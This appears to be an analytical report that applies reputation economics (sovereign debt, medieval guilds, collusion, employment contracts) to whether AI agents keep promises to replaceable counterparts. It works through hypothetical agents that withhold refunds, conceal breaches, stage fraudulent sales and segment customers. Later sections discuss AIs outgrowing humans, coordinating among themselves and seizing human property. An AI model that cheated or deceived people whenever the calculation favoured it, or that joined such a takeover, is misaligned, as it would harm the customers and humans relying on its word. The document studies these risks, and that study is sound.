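# Whether AI agents with many counterparts keep commitments to parties they can replace

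## The question and the basic model of reputation

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that acts over time and makes commitments as it orders stock, quotes prices, agrees to delivery dates and promises to correct mistakes. One agent can deal with thousands or millions of people and institutions at once, called its counterparts, and could lose almost any one of them with little harm to itself. Whether it would still keep its word to each is largely a question about reputation. Economists studied versions of this question long before AI systems made promises, chiefly for firms, borrowing governments and medieval rulers.

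Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop with a million customers and aims to make the shop money. It has promised one customer a twenty-dollar refund for a parcel that never arrived, and no court will hear her claim. The agent can pay her, or it can not pay and keep both the twenty dollars and its other 999,999 customers. Language models running simulated shops have already faced this choice. An agent with good values would pay because it owes the money. What else would make an agent pay?

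### Why a court may not settle the matter

In ordinary commerce, the law is part of the answer. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, describe the standard remedy for a breach, or broken promise, in which the court orders the party in breach to pay for the harm it caused. In their example, a worker who leaves for a better wage owes the firm exactly the difference in wages, so he gains nothing by leaving.

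That remedy works only if someone finds it worth claiming. In *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Daniel Filan (2025) said that a thief took his phone in Britain, and that going back to pursue the matter would have cost him more than the phone. A twenty-dollar refund is even less worth pursuing. Courts can also be slow. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson 2010), a survey of the theory, cites evidence that even in countries with highly developed legal systems, it can be hard to collect on a bounced cheque.

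AI systems also have no legal standing. Peter Salib, the law professor Filan was interviewing, said in 2025 that an AI system is its owner's property, that it has no recourse if someone breaks an agreement with it, and that any money in its wallet belongs by default to the owner. The customer's claim is therefore against the company behind the agent, which she has to find, and sometimes she can't. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies markets on public blockchains where an agent can take payments and collect ratings under an identity that can't be traced to an accountable person.

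It might be impossible to enforce commitments against a very capable agent even if everyone knew who it was. Salib excludes from his argument any AI so powerful that it has nothing to fear from humans. He also notes that a contract in which AIs promised not to destroy humanity would be worthless, since a breach would leave no judges to enforce it. States already present a milder form of the problem because, as Malcomson notes, nobody can enforce a contract on a sovereign body, even when all the relevant facts are public. Models of sovereign debt and medieval trade are therefore a natural starting point for an account of AI agents, though Salib doubts that reputation can support a complex economy without law to back it.

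### The condition for keeping one promise

Without a court, the agent's reason to keep a commitment has to come from its future dealings. Malcomson calls an agreement self-enforcing when the parties stick to it because the continuing relationship is worth more to them than a breach. A supplier who delivers shoddy goods saves money now but loses the buyer's future business. If the profit from that business is large enough, he delivers what he promised.

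Three quantities determine whether the agent keeps its commitment. The temptation, *g*, is what the agent gains immediately by breaching. The value of the relationship, *v*, is what the agent earns from it in each period. The discount factor, *δ* (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values the next period relative to this one. An agent with a δ of 0.9 treats a dollar next period as worth ninety cents now, and a dollar the period after that as worth eighty-one cents. The agent in these models may be a supplier, a government or a ruler, and the arithmetic is the same for each.

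Suppose that a breach ends the relationship for good. The agent keeps *g* and gives up *v* in every later period, so it keeps its promise if

*g* ≤ *δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* + … = *δv* / (1 − *δ*).

The right-hand side is the relationship's continuation value, which is what the relationship is worth to the agent from the next period on, discounted to today. If one unit is twenty dollars and the shop earns one unit per period from each customer, then *v* = 1. With *δ* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The temptation to keep the refund is only 1, well below 9, so the agent pays it.

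The quantity *v* is the profit an agent earns beyond what it could earn without the relationship, and Malcomson stresses that it must be strictly positive. Where free entry competes all profit away, *v* is zero and the condition fails for any promise that costs anything to keep. An agent that sells at cost in a crowded market offers its customers a low price, but it has no profit from the relationship to lose by treating them dishonestly.

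Fahn and colleagues use the discount factor to capture both the parties' time preferences and the stability of their relationship. If an agent weighs the next period at 0.9 but there is an even chance that its operator will withdraw it before then, its effective discount factor is 0.45. The right-hand side then drops from 9 to about 0.8, so the agent does better by withholding the same refund.

The temptation to cheat also changes with an agent's reputation. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, a better and longer record brings an agent more business, so it holds more of its customers' money at any moment. This makes a good reputation more valuable to keep, but it also increases what the agent can gain by abusing it. The agent can take a share of the money, abandon its record and start again from a worse position. Whether it does so depends on how long rebuilding takes and how much it costs.

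Finally, the customer has to notice the breach. Malcomson includes a probability of detection, *ρ* (rho). If an undetected breach changes nothing, the expected loss is *ρ* times the full loss. If the customer discovers one breach in ten, for example, a full loss of 9 becomes an expected loss of 0.9.

### Dispensable counterparts

Most shops can replace a lost customer, which the calculation so far has left out. Suppose a replacement arrives after one empty period and is worth just as much as the customer who left. The agent then loses only one period's profit, discounted once, which is *δv*, or 0.9. This is a tenth of the earlier loss and less than the refund of 1, so the refund is no longer worth paying.

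The fall doesn't depend on the agent reforming afterwards. An agent that cheats every new customer earns 1 + *g* every second period, while an honest agent earns 1 every period. Cheating is more profitable whenever *g* exceeds 0.9, the same threshold as before.

Fahn and colleagues give the condition in a form that shows what has happened. A promise holds if the immediate gain from breach is no greater than *δ* times the difference between two futures, the one that follows performance and the one that follows breach. In the shop, the future after performance is worth 10, counted from the next period. The future after breach was worth nothing when the customer was irreplaceable. With a replacement one period away it is worth 9. The relationship is as profitable as it ever was, and the agent simply has somewhere else to go. (In the full theory the two futures are joint ones, because a counterpart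 who gains from the relationship can offer the agent a bonus for good conduct. A customer waiting for twenty dollars is in no position to do that.)

A *dispensable counterpart* is one whose departure alone loses the agent little, because others remain or a replacement comes. The size of the loss depends on how fast the agent can make it up, not simply on how many counterparts it has. If every customer were irreplaceable, the shop would lose 9 when one left, whether it had ten customers or ten million. The loss falls to about 5.9 if a replacement arrives after ten empty periods, and to about 3.7 if one arrives after five. With no delay the loss is zero, and the agent would break any promise that it gained by breaking.

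Cooperation can survive when partners are easy to replace. Malcomson lists several reasons a new relationship can be worse than an old one, including the time it takes to find a partner and investments that are useful only with the present partner. Kranton's *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships* (1996) shows that people can sustain cooperation even when they can always start afresh, provided each new relationship begins with a "bond", a period in which the parties benefit less than they will later. If each new customer of the shop bought so cautiously that the agent earned nothing for two periods, a breach would lose it three periods of earnings instead of one, worth about 2.4, and it would again have reason to give the refund. Kranton recognized that the bond is fragile. Two new partners may prefer to skip it, because everyone else's insistence on a bond already gives them enough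 reason to stay together. A shop that competes for customers with first-order discounts does the opposite of what her solution requires.

### What kind of agent the model describes

All of this assumes that the agent has lasting goals, plans ahead and cares about its future dealings. Salib makes much the same assumption when he describes systems that pursue their own goals coherently and rationally over time. This is a substantial assumption, because a system that treated each conversation as its last would have a discount factor of zero, and the threat of losing future business would not influence it. Any pressure to keep commitments would have to come through the company that runs it.

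The dealings must also have no known end. In a known last period, the agent has no future dealings to lose, so it breaches. Its counterpart foresees this, so the agent has nothing to lose by breaching in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Standard theory therefore predicts no cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does) that both sides know will run for a fixed number of rounds. But Fahn and colleagues point out that experimenters have known since the 1950s that players often cooperate in the early rounds, and that theorists can explain this if each player is unsure what the other wants.

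That uncertainty makes good values, which were set aside at the beginning, relevant again. *Models of Sovereign Debt* (Cole and Kehoe, 1997) distinguishes two types of government that borrow abroad. The "normal" type cares only about what it can consume, now and later, so it keeps promises only when it has an incentive to. The "honest" type has the same preferences, except that it suffers a large additional loss, *M*, whenever it breaks a contract. It keeps its promise if *g* ≤ *δv*/(1 − *δ*) + *M*. If *M* is large enough, this always holds, and the honest type keeps its promise because of its character, however replaceable the other party is.

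Being replaceable is a problem for a customer only with the second kind of agent, which keeps its word when breaking it would lose more than it gains. An agent that values keeping its word pays the refund whether it has one customer or a million. An outsider can't easily tell the two apart, because both pay when the gain from refusing is smaller than the loss. A spotless record of small refunds is therefore consistent with either. The two behave differently when the gain from refusing grows or a replacement becomes easy to find, which is when the customer most needs to know which kind she is dealing with.

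Scholars disagree about whether relying on an incentive-driven agent counts as trust. Malcomson quotes the economist Bentley MacLeod, for whom one party trusts another when future trade is worth more than the gain from defecting. He contrasts this with Charles Sabel's view that cooperation resting on "continuous calculation of self-interest" is not trust. If Sabel is right, the customer is forecasting the agent's calculations rather than trusting it, and she should revise her forecast whenever the agent's incentives change.

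If counterparts think an agent might be honest, even a merely calculating agent has reason to keep its commitments so that it passes for honest, since a single breach can expose it. In Cole and Kehoe's model, the honest government never breaks a commitment to anyone, so lenders who see a government default on another group learn that it is not the honest type and have reason to trust it less themselves.

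### Three positions

The refund calculation assumed that only the wronged customer would react. Cole and Kehoe call this *partial reputation*, in which conduct in one relationship affects trust only in that relationship. Under *general reputation*, it affects trust in every relationship, through a *reputation spillover* in which a breach towards one party lowers the trust of parties who were not harmed.

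An agent might escape the discipline of a general reputation in three ways. It might keep its relationships separate, so that a breach in one has no effect on the others (*segmentation*). It might hide the breach or its responsibility for it (*concealment*). Or it might no longer need what its counterparts provide (*outgrowing*), in which case their trust loses its value to the agent whether or not they know about the breach.

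This report considers three positions on whether an agent with many counterparts would keep its commitments. The first is that it would, because breaking a commitment to one counterpart could damage its reputation with all the others. Cole and Kehoe provide the economic basis for this position.

The second is that the agent can drop its counterparts one at a time. This point is based on two studies of medieval trade, *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) and Avner Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. In both, a ruler can rob some merchants while protecting the rest, and when the volume of trade is high, the marginal merchant is worth almost nothing to him.

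The third is that the agent may stop needing any of its counterparts. This idea comes from Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff, who argued that a government able to save safely abroad does best to default at some point, invest what it owed and never borrow again. Cole and Kehoe restate the argument in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review* (1997).

For the customer with the missing parcel, the positions imply very different losses for the agent. If one unpaid refund drove away all million customers for good, the agent would lose nine million units to gain one. If it lost only her and replaced her a period later, it would lose 0.9 units. If it no longer needed customers, it would lose nothing. The most accurate figure depends on whether one breach damages an agent's standing with everyone, whether people can see the breach at all, and whether customers it did not harm would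 act on what they saw. How agents treat replaceable parties today is also evidence.

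## The case that many counterparts bind an agent more tightly

Having many customers gives an agent a reason to treat each of them well if everyone hears when it cheats one. Economists worked this idea out most carefully for governments that borrow abroad, in reply to an argument that a borrower's good reputation with its lenders is worth nothing.

### Why a borrower may not fear losing its lenders

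Lenders have little hold over a foreign government that refuses to repay them, now that default no longer leads to military invasion, as it could in the nineteenth century. In 1981 Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz suggested that governments repay anyway because a default would make it harder to borrow in future. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that this fear can't support lending to a small country. Their argument assumes that the country can save abroad at the market rate of interest even after defaulting.

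Cole and Kehoe give a short version of the argument in their article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A government can start a project every second period that costs one unit and pays *A* units a period later. It has no money at first, so it borrows the unit. Lenders compete and have the same discount factor *δ* as the government, so they ask for 1/*δ* back. If *δ* = 0.9 and *A* = 1.5, the government repays about 1.11 and has 0.39 left to spend, and it can repeat this for as long as it likes.

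Now suppose the government defaults when it holds 1.5 and owes 1.11. It puts 0.9 into a Swiss bank and spends the other 0.6. A period later the deposit has grown to 1, which is enough to start the project without a loan. A period after that, the government holds 1.5 again, and it again saves 0.9 and spends 0.6. The lenders have cut it off for good, but it no longer needs to borrow, and it spends 0.6 each round instead of 0.39.

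A different repayment schedule wouldn't help the lenders. In Cole and Kehoe's proof, a loan can't exceed the cost of the project, because a government that owed more would certainly default. The debt, discounted to the start, must therefore shrink towards zero in the long run, so it peaks in some period. From then on the government is, on balance, paying its lenders back, which makes the peak a good time to default. The government can deposit the payment it was about to make, draw on those savings wherever it would have borrowed, buy and invest exactly what it had planned, and still have money left over. Lenders who can follow this reasoning never make the first loan, so the model's only equilibrium has no debt.

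All of this depends on the savings being safe. The Swiss bankers in the model take deposits from any government, whatever its record, and always give them back. Earlier writers had assumed, sometimes without saying so, that a government in default couldn't save.

An online shop run by an AI agent is in a similar position when it takes payment before delivery, because its customers are in effect lending it the money to buy stock. If the agent kept a month's payments and delivered nothing, it could use that money to buy stock from then on and would no longer need customers to pay in advance. But it would still lose the profit on everything those customers would have bought. Cole and Kehoe's reply to Bulow and Rogoff starts from a loss like this one.

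### How a default reaches people who lent nothing

Bulow and Rogoff concluded that if reputation can't support lending, direct sanctions must. Cole and Kehoe accept the premise but reject the conclusion, finding little evidence that twentieth-century creditors had sanctions heavy enough to explain repayment. They point instead to the many people a government deals with besides its lenders. Oil companies drill wells and shopkeepers open tortilla shops trusting that the government won't tax away the proceeds, and any of them may take a default on foreign debt as a warning.

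Cole and Kehoe's example is Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10 percent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies, one of which he later nationalized. Capital began to leave faster, even though the government needed less outside money when it paid its creditors less. In 1987 García announced a plan to nationalize the banks and insurance companies, so the investors who had left were right to worry. This is Cole and Kehoe's interpretation of a single case, and investors have other reasons to take money out of a country with a heavy debt.

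In the model, a default could warn people who weren't party to the loan. Bankers and workers don't know whether the government is the normal type or the honest type, which keeps its word to both groups. A default to either group therefore shows both that the government is normal. Once workers know this, they reason backwards from the model's known last period and refuse to work at all. A normal government foresees that breaking one promise would lose it everyone's trust, including the workers' labor, so it either keeps both promises or breaks both.

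This works even if people think the government is unlikely to be honest. Let *p* be the probability they give to the government being honest, and *σ* the probability that a normal government would have kept the promise it has just kept. After a kept promise, their estimate becomes *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*σ*). They learn a good deal if a normal government would probably have broken the promise, and nothing if it was sure to keep it (*σ* = 1).

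Suppose workers cost the government two thirds of what they produce, and they initially think there is a 1 percent chance that it is honest. In a relationship of 100 periods, Cole and Kehoe's formula implies that a normal government will keep its promises to them with certainty for the first 89. It then starts to randomize between paying and cheating, and it cheats in the last period. It keeps its promises for those 89 periods entirely out of self-interest, and its incentive to do so depends on the workers' initial belief that it might be honest.

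A default on foreign bankers affects workers' trust only if they think it possible that the government is honest with everyone. If the only alternative they could imagine was a government loyal to its own citizens and indifferent to foreigners, they would learn nothing about their wages from the default. Cole and Kehoe acknowledge that some kinds of uncertainty produce no spillover, though they say their result holds if people allow for at least one type of government that hates breaking both contracts. Experiments would be needed to show whether people generalize in this way about AI agents.

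In a version of the model with no last period, spillover is only one of several possible outcomes. Workers might stop working for a government that defaults on its bankers, or they might keep working as long as they are paid. If the government expects them to keep working, it has no reason to repay the bankers, and the bankers have no reason to lend. The two outcomes differ only in how each group expects the others to respond. Cole and Kehoe prefer the outcome with spillover because the slight suspicion that the government is honest produces it. Someone who doubts that people have such suspicions about software would have less reason to prefer that outcome.

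### What the other relationships must be worth

Even perfect spillover may not be enough to deter default. Suppose a government borrows on identical terms from a group of bankers in each of two countries, and both groups will cut it off if it defaults on either. If default would be worthwhile with only one group, it is also worthwhile with two, because defaulting on both doubles both the gain and the loss. The same is true with a thousand groups, since a government that can replace one loan with its own savings can replace a thousand the same way.

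So the distrust has to spread to a relationship that savings can't replace. Cole and Kehoe's article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis divides relationships into two kinds. In a relationship with *transient benefits*, the value of behaving well eventually falls to nearly nothing. Good standing with lenders, for example, loses nearly all its value when the debt passes its peak. Other examples are building a single space station together and protecting a fixed stock of intellectual property. Adding relationships of this kind does nothing to support the debt, because eventually the government no longer needs to behave well in any of them. In a relationship with *enduring benefits*, behaving well is always valuable. The simplest case is a project that employs workers and yields the same surplus in every period.

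The surplus also has to be large enough. Suppose the project employs *N* workers, each of whom produces *A* and earns a wage *w*. When the loan and the wages fall due together, the government can keep 1/*δ* + *wN* by paying neither. It then loses a surplus of (*A* − *w*)*N* in every later period, so it pays both if

1/*δ* + *wN* ≤ *δ*(*A* − *w*)*N* / (1 − *δ*).

This is the condition for paying the refund, applied to a new setting, with the temptation on the left and the continuation value on the right. With *δ* = 0.9, *A* = 1.5, a wage of 1 and a single worker, the temptation is 2.11 and the continuation value is 4.5, so the government repays its bankers even though their future loans are worth nothing to it. If the project were a fifth of that size, the temptation would be 1.31 and the continuation value only 0.9, so the government would default. Bankers could still lend it up to about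 0.63 of a unit, because the surplus would cover a debt that small.

For the AI shop, this means that the profit on later sales to all customers protects each customer's advance payment. A shop that sells at cost has no such profit, however many customers it has. The profit must also continue. An agent set up to sell one batch of concert tickets would have many customers, but its profit would end with the batch, so its reputation would be worth very little by the time it sold the last ticket.

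### Pooling a thousand promises

Under partial reputation, the agent with the unpaid refund had little to fear from one customer's departure because another would soon replace her. If everyone learns of the breach, the replacement learns of it too and may not come. A counterpart is dispensable only while others are willing to deal with the agent in her place. This is the main reason to think that general reputation could protect even the least important customer.

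Suppose an agent has 1,000 counterparts, each worth 1 per period. With *δ* = 0.9, each relationship has a continuation value of 9, and together they are worth 9,000. The agent has made each counterpart a promise, and would gain 15 by breaking any one of them. If each counterpart responded only to her own treatment, the agent would break every promise, because 15 is more than 9. With full spillover, one breach loses the agent all 1,000 counterparts for good. Cheating one counterpart would then gain the agent 15 but lose it 9,000, so a calculating agent would not do it.

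But an agent that will lose all its counterparts after cheating one has no reason to stop there. If it cheats all 1,000, it gains 15,000 and still loses only 9,000, which leaves it 6,000 ahead. Under full spillover, the agent only needs to compare keeping every promise with breaking every promise. It keeps them all if the temptations add up to no more than the continuation values. When the counterparts are all alike, their number cancels from both sides, leaving the same condition as for a single counterpart.

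The result changes when the counterparts differ. Let 500 of the promises have a temptation of 15, as before, and the other 500 a temptation of 2. By cheating everyone, the agent now gains 8,500 (7,500 + 1,000) but loses 9,000 in continuation value, so it keeps every promise, including the 500 it would have broken if each had been its only one. The low-temptation promises each have 7 units of continuation value to spare, or 3,500 in all, which covers the shortfall of 6 on each high-temptation promise, or 3,000 in all.

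The strong relationships can support only a limited number of large promises. With 538 large promises and 462 small ones, the agent would gain 8,994 by cheating everyone, and it still keeps its word. If one of the small promises is replaced by a large one, the gain rises to 9,007 and the agent does better to cheat everyone. The 461 people with small promises are then worse off for standing together with the others, because they would have been safe if each had judged the agent only by how it treated them personally.

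Spillover therefore protects a counterpart from being singled out and allows strong relationships to support weak ones. It doesn't by itself prevent an agent from *repudiating* (openly and deliberately breaching) its commitments to everyone at once.

It takes very little spillover to protect one person from being singled out. With a temptation of 15 and a loss of 9, the agent would gain 6 by cheating her. If one bystander also left for good, the loss would be 18 and the agent would have no reason to cheat her. That is one bystander in 999 in a group of 1,000, and roughly one in a million in a group of a million. Because the share who have to react shrinks as more people hear about a breach, having many counterparts does bind the agent more tightly in this respect, provided that those who leave aren't replaced.

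Promises that fall due at different times, as a shop's deliveries and refunds do, also bind an agent more tightly, because it can't cheat everyone at once. Suppose that the 1,000 large promises fall due in turn, 100 in each period, and that news of a breach reaches everyone before the next period begins. The agent can then cheat only 100 people before the rest leave. It would gain 1,500 and lose 9,000, so it keeps its word, even though each promise has a temptation of 15 and the agent would break it if it stood alone.

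However, the agent may be able to choose when to cheat, as Bulow and Rogoff's borrower does when it waits for its debt to peak. A shop that planned to cheat could advertise a large sale, take payment from as many customers as possible, and deliver nothing. To judge her risk, a customer would need to know how much the agent owes to everyone on the day her order is due, and customers can rarely find that out.

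### Rival firms and workforces

Economists who study competition arrived at the same arithmetic because they worried that firms would keep their promises to collude. Two firms that sell in the same market can both profit by keeping prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked whether firms collude more easily when they compete in several markets. One might expect so, since a firm that cuts its price in one market could face a price war in all of them.

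They first show that meeting in more markets doesn't help firms collude if the firms are identical, the markets are identical and the cost of producing each unit is constant. A firm that expects retaliation in every market will undercut in every market, so its gain and its loss both grow in proportion to the number of markets. The 1,000 identical promises are an example of this case. Contact across markets matters when the markets differ. Firms may then have more reason than they need to keep prices high in one market, and they can use the excess to sustain collusion in another where it would otherwise break down. The 500 small promises supported the 500 large ones in the same way.

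The comparison with an AI agent is imperfect because the agent's customers are mostly strangers to one another. In Bernheim and Whinston's setting, the firm that loses sales in one market is the same firm that retaliates in the others, so it knows what happened and has reason to respond. A customer waiting for a sofa loses nothing when the agent refuses someone else a refund, and may never hear of it. Bernheim and Whinston's result therefore supports the arithmetic of pooling, but it gives no reason to expect separate customers to behave like a single rival.

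An employer is closer to the AI agent's case because its workers are separate people. *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship* (Levin, 2002) compares two ways a firm can make informal promises, such as a promise to reward good work. The firm can make them to its whole workforce, so that a worker who sees a colleague cheated treats it as a breach of his own agreement, or it can make them separately to individuals or small groups. Levin finds that promises to the whole workforce bind the firm more strongly and so motivate workers better.

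This suggests that an agent might want its counterparts to share information about how it treats them. If the agent with 1,000 counterparts dealt with each separately, nobody would believe a promise that it could gain more than 9 by breaking. If they pooled their responses, half of them could believe a promise that it could gain 15 by breaking. A shop that people trust with larger orders makes more money, so it has some reason to publish its record and offer everyone the same terms.

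It would lose some flexibility in return. Levin's firm struggles to adjust its promises to the whole workforce when circumstances change. If it needs to cut one department, for example, workers elsewhere may take the cut as a breach. An AI shop that ended free returns in one region because of fraud there might have the same trouble with customers in every other region, who can see the change but not the reason for it. Separate promises make such changes easier, and Levin uses this trade-off to explain why firms rely on temporary workers and divide their staff into two tiers with different terms. Such a firm is bound tightly to some workers and loosely to the rest. An AI agent could do the same with its customers, and those on the looser terms would get little protection from the others.

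### Humans who have nothing left to trade

In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) makes a related argument about a future in which AIs are vastly more capable than people. He compares humans in that future to someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree, who has few skills to sell, needs the locals to respect his property but doesn't need them to want his work or share his values. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably among such AIs if the AIs kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves.

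Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, published a day later, offers a reason the AIs might go on respecting it. He writes that a majority could at any time agree to rob or kill a small group, and that people could do this to retirees now. But the first attack is hard to organize, and it makes the next one easier, so everyone who takes part has more reason to fear becoming a victim later. He quotes a 1994 essay in which the short people who kill all the tall people tonight have to wonder whether the blond people will be killed next week. Hanson adds that a group with many ties to the rest of society is harder to attack, because its members hear of the plan early and can retaliate or suggest another target.

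The argument resembles Cole and Kehoe's. Humans who produce nothing are like the bankers, whose future loans have no value to the government. The AIs' dealings with one another are like the labor project, which has large benefits that don't run out. Taking human property would be profitable on its own, but the AIs would lose more than they gained if it endangered the contracts and property they rely on among themselves. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require humans to have anything to sell or any power to punish. But it requires the AIs to see robbing humans as a threat to themselves, and they might instead adopt a separate rule for humans.

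Hanson has since restated the argument in *Chalmers Reply #2*, where he recommends strict legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining the rest of contract law. His book *The Age of Em* applies the idea to emulations, working copies of human brains that run on computers. He thinks emulations may be reluctant to rob ordinary humans if both depend on connected legal and financial systems. A critic writing for Econlib called that argument much weaker than it looks.

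Guive Assadi gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last revised in January 2026. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He notes that property in Alaska, excluding federal property, is worth roughly a trillion dollars, and that the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it without Alaska being able to stop them. He argues that they refrain mainly because everyone else would then fear for their own property, and would work and invest less. If AIs could own property and earn wages, he argues, they would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

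Assadi supports this with the history of Soviet Russia. In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. His essay mentions that the country was also recovering from a world war and fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for the whole collapse. A more serious problem is that the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone who produced anything. The collapse is therefore evidence that general confiscation ruins an economy, but much weaker evidence that an economy would suffer if only one unproductive group lost its property.

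Andrew Jackson's treatment of the Cherokee, also in Assadi's essay, fits the question better. Jackson's administration broke the United States government's treaties with the Cherokee and sent them to Oklahoma. According to Assadi, other tribes then found it much harder to take American offers seriously, and the wars that followed were worse and more costly. This is reputation spillover of the kind Cole and Kehoe describe, because people who hadn't suffered the breach drew conclusions from it. But the prospect of losing the other tribes' trust didn't save the Cherokee. The other tribes also had reason to expect the same treatment, so the case doesn't show whether parties in a safer position would have reacted at all.

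Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* rests partly on the observation that people don't rob retirees. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* objects that this is poor evidence for the power of law, because most people feel compassion for the old and would leave them alone even if robbing them were safe, while AIs might feel no such compassion. The essay suggests looking instead at groups that many people would be glad to rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. It tentatively concludes that societies treat these groups badly, but usually much better than they would without law. It still finds Hanson's mechanism plausible for AIs, because anyone who tries to organize a majority against a minority risks exposure and punishment, even if the participants feel nothing for the victims.

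Filan also objected to Assadi that an Alaskan is much like any other American, so other Americans can easily imagine being robbed next, but an AI that does useful work has less reason to see itself in a human who does none. Assadi replied that better systems will eventually replace the AI, which will then be in the position humans are in now, with property it accumulated earlier and nothing to offer. It would therefore do well not to set a precedent that those who are no longer useful can be robbed.

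The reply is good, but Filan pointed out that it assumes AI progress will continue after AIs overtake humans, and that the new systems will be different enough from the old ones to replace them. An AI that expected upgrades to keep it useful would have less to fear. Assadi asked why humans couldn't have upgrades too, and Filan answered that AIs are probably easier to modify, since engineers can record their training data and inspect all their neurons.

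Hanson's argument also works only if there are many AIs that depend on one another. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* observes that if three agents had as much power as everyone else combined, they could organize a takeover far more easily than millions could. Assadi accepts that his own case fails for a single AI that has outgrown the rest of the world, because it would have no other agents to frighten. He thinks it would also fail if AIs could coordinate so well that they didn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Such AIs could take everything from humans and still trust one another.

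## The case that an agent can drop counterparts one at a time

An agent that cheats one counterpart risks losing them all only if they respond as a group. Foreign merchants in the Middle Ages often didn't respond as a group, so a ruler could seize one nation's goods, or fail to protect its traders from a mob, while still protecting everyone else. Greif and colleagues modeled this in 1994, with the ruler as the agent and the merchants as his counterparts. They concluded that as trade grows, a ruler has less and less reason to keep his word to any one merchant, unless the merchants organize.

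### Why the last merchant is worth so little

In the model, each merchant pays the ruler a tax, and the ruler spends money protecting each one. The total value of trade rises as merchants arrive, until it reaches a peak that Greif and colleagues call the efficient level. Growth slows to almost nothing near the peak, so the total barely changes if one merchant leaves. The ruler therefore loses almost no tax when a merchant leaves, but he saves as much by neglecting that merchant as by neglecting any other.

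Suppose that *x* merchants produce trade worth 2*x* − *x*²/1,000 in each period. Trade peaks at 1,000 units, with 1,000 merchants. The ruler takes a tax of 0.2 on each unit and spends 0.1 on protection, which leaves him 100 per period. His discount factor is 0.9. If he leaves one merchant unprotected, he saves 0.1. That merchant never comes back, so trade falls from 1,000 to 999.999, and the ruler loses 0.0001 in every later period. The present value of those losses is 0.0009, less than a hundredth of what he saved.

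More generally, let *f*(*x*) be the value of trade with *x* merchants, *f*′(*x*) the value that one more merchant would add, *τ* the tax and *c* the cost of protection. If only the merchants he cheats stay away, the ruler keeps his word to all of them only if

*c f*(*x*) ≤ *δ*(*τ* − *c*) *x f*′(*x*) / (1 − *δ*).

The left side measures what the ruler saves by starting to cheat a small share of the merchants, and the right side measures what he loses. At the peak, *f*′(*x*) is zero, so the right side is also zero. The condition then fails however patient the ruler is, whereas a patient enough shop would always refund an irreplaceable customer.

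In the example, the ruler stops cheating merchants when about 941 are left, because each one who remains becomes worth more to him as others leave. In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif calls this a paradox, because by abusing some merchants the ruler makes his promises to the rest more believable. Merchants who foresee the abuse stay at home, so the number who trade never grows past about 941.

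An AI agent could be in the ruler's position if it worked near the limit of its capacity. For example, an agent that books repairs for a busy firm may find that the newest client adds almost nothing to profit, because serving him delays everyone else. But an online shop with room in its warehouse may earn as much profit from its millionth customer as from its first. In that case, it could lose a customer without losing profit only if someone else would replace her.

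Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) point out in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that the result also depends on what the ruler gains by cheating. Greif and colleagues assume that a ruler who neglects one merchant saves the average cost of protecting a merchant. But the last merchant adds almost nothing to the trade that needs protection. If the ruler saved only the extra cost of protecting that merchant, he would save 0.0001 and lose 0.0009, so he would protect the merchant without pressure from a guild.

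Von der Fehr and Harbord accept that the original result holds again if the ruler takes the merchant's goods instead of neglecting him, because the last merchant's goods are worth as much as any other merchant's. Refusing a refund is more like taking goods than neglecting a merchant, because the agent keeps the full twenty dollars however little the customer adds to its business.

### What it takes to protect the last merchant

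When trade is at its efficient level, a single cheated merchant can't make the ruler keep his word by refusing to return. Greif and colleagues then suppose that several other merchants hear of each breach and also stay away, without anyone to coordinate them. This doesn't support efficient trade either, because each merchant in the formal model is vanishingly small, and the ruler loses almost nothing even if ten or a hundred stay away for every victim.

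Word of mouth does a little better with 1,000 merchants. The ruler saves 0.1 by cheating one merchant and loses only 0.09 if nine others leave too, so ten others must leave to deter him. With a million merchants and a peak of the same shape, 333 others must leave. A single bystander was enough in the earlier example of 1,000 pooled promises because each counterpart was worth a full unit per period. Here, losing a bystander costs the ruler as little as losing the victim. The share who must leave falls from about 1 percent to 0.03 percent as the crowd grows, but a victim who can warn ten friends may not know 333 people.

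A guild can warn every merchant. If it calls an embargo and they all obey, the ruler has to weigh what he saves by cheating one merchant against his average profit per merchant, instead of his profit on the last one. He keeps his word if *c* ≤ *δ*(*τ* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*), which in the example is 0.1 ≤ 0.9. The guild doesn't even need to notice every breach. Suppose he cheats one merchant out of 1,000, and the guild has only a one in 1,000 chance of discovering it. He saves 0.1 but risks future profit worth 900, an expected loss of 0.9.

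So a guild with no power over its members can support efficient trade, but only if the members choose to obey it. In this equilibrium they obey because they expect the ruler to cheat anyone who trades during the embargo. Greif and colleagues find that expectation implausible. A ruler desperate for trade would surely welcome a merchant who broke the embargo, and since merchants are scarce during an embargo, he would have good reason to treat this one well, perhaps even by offering a lower tax.

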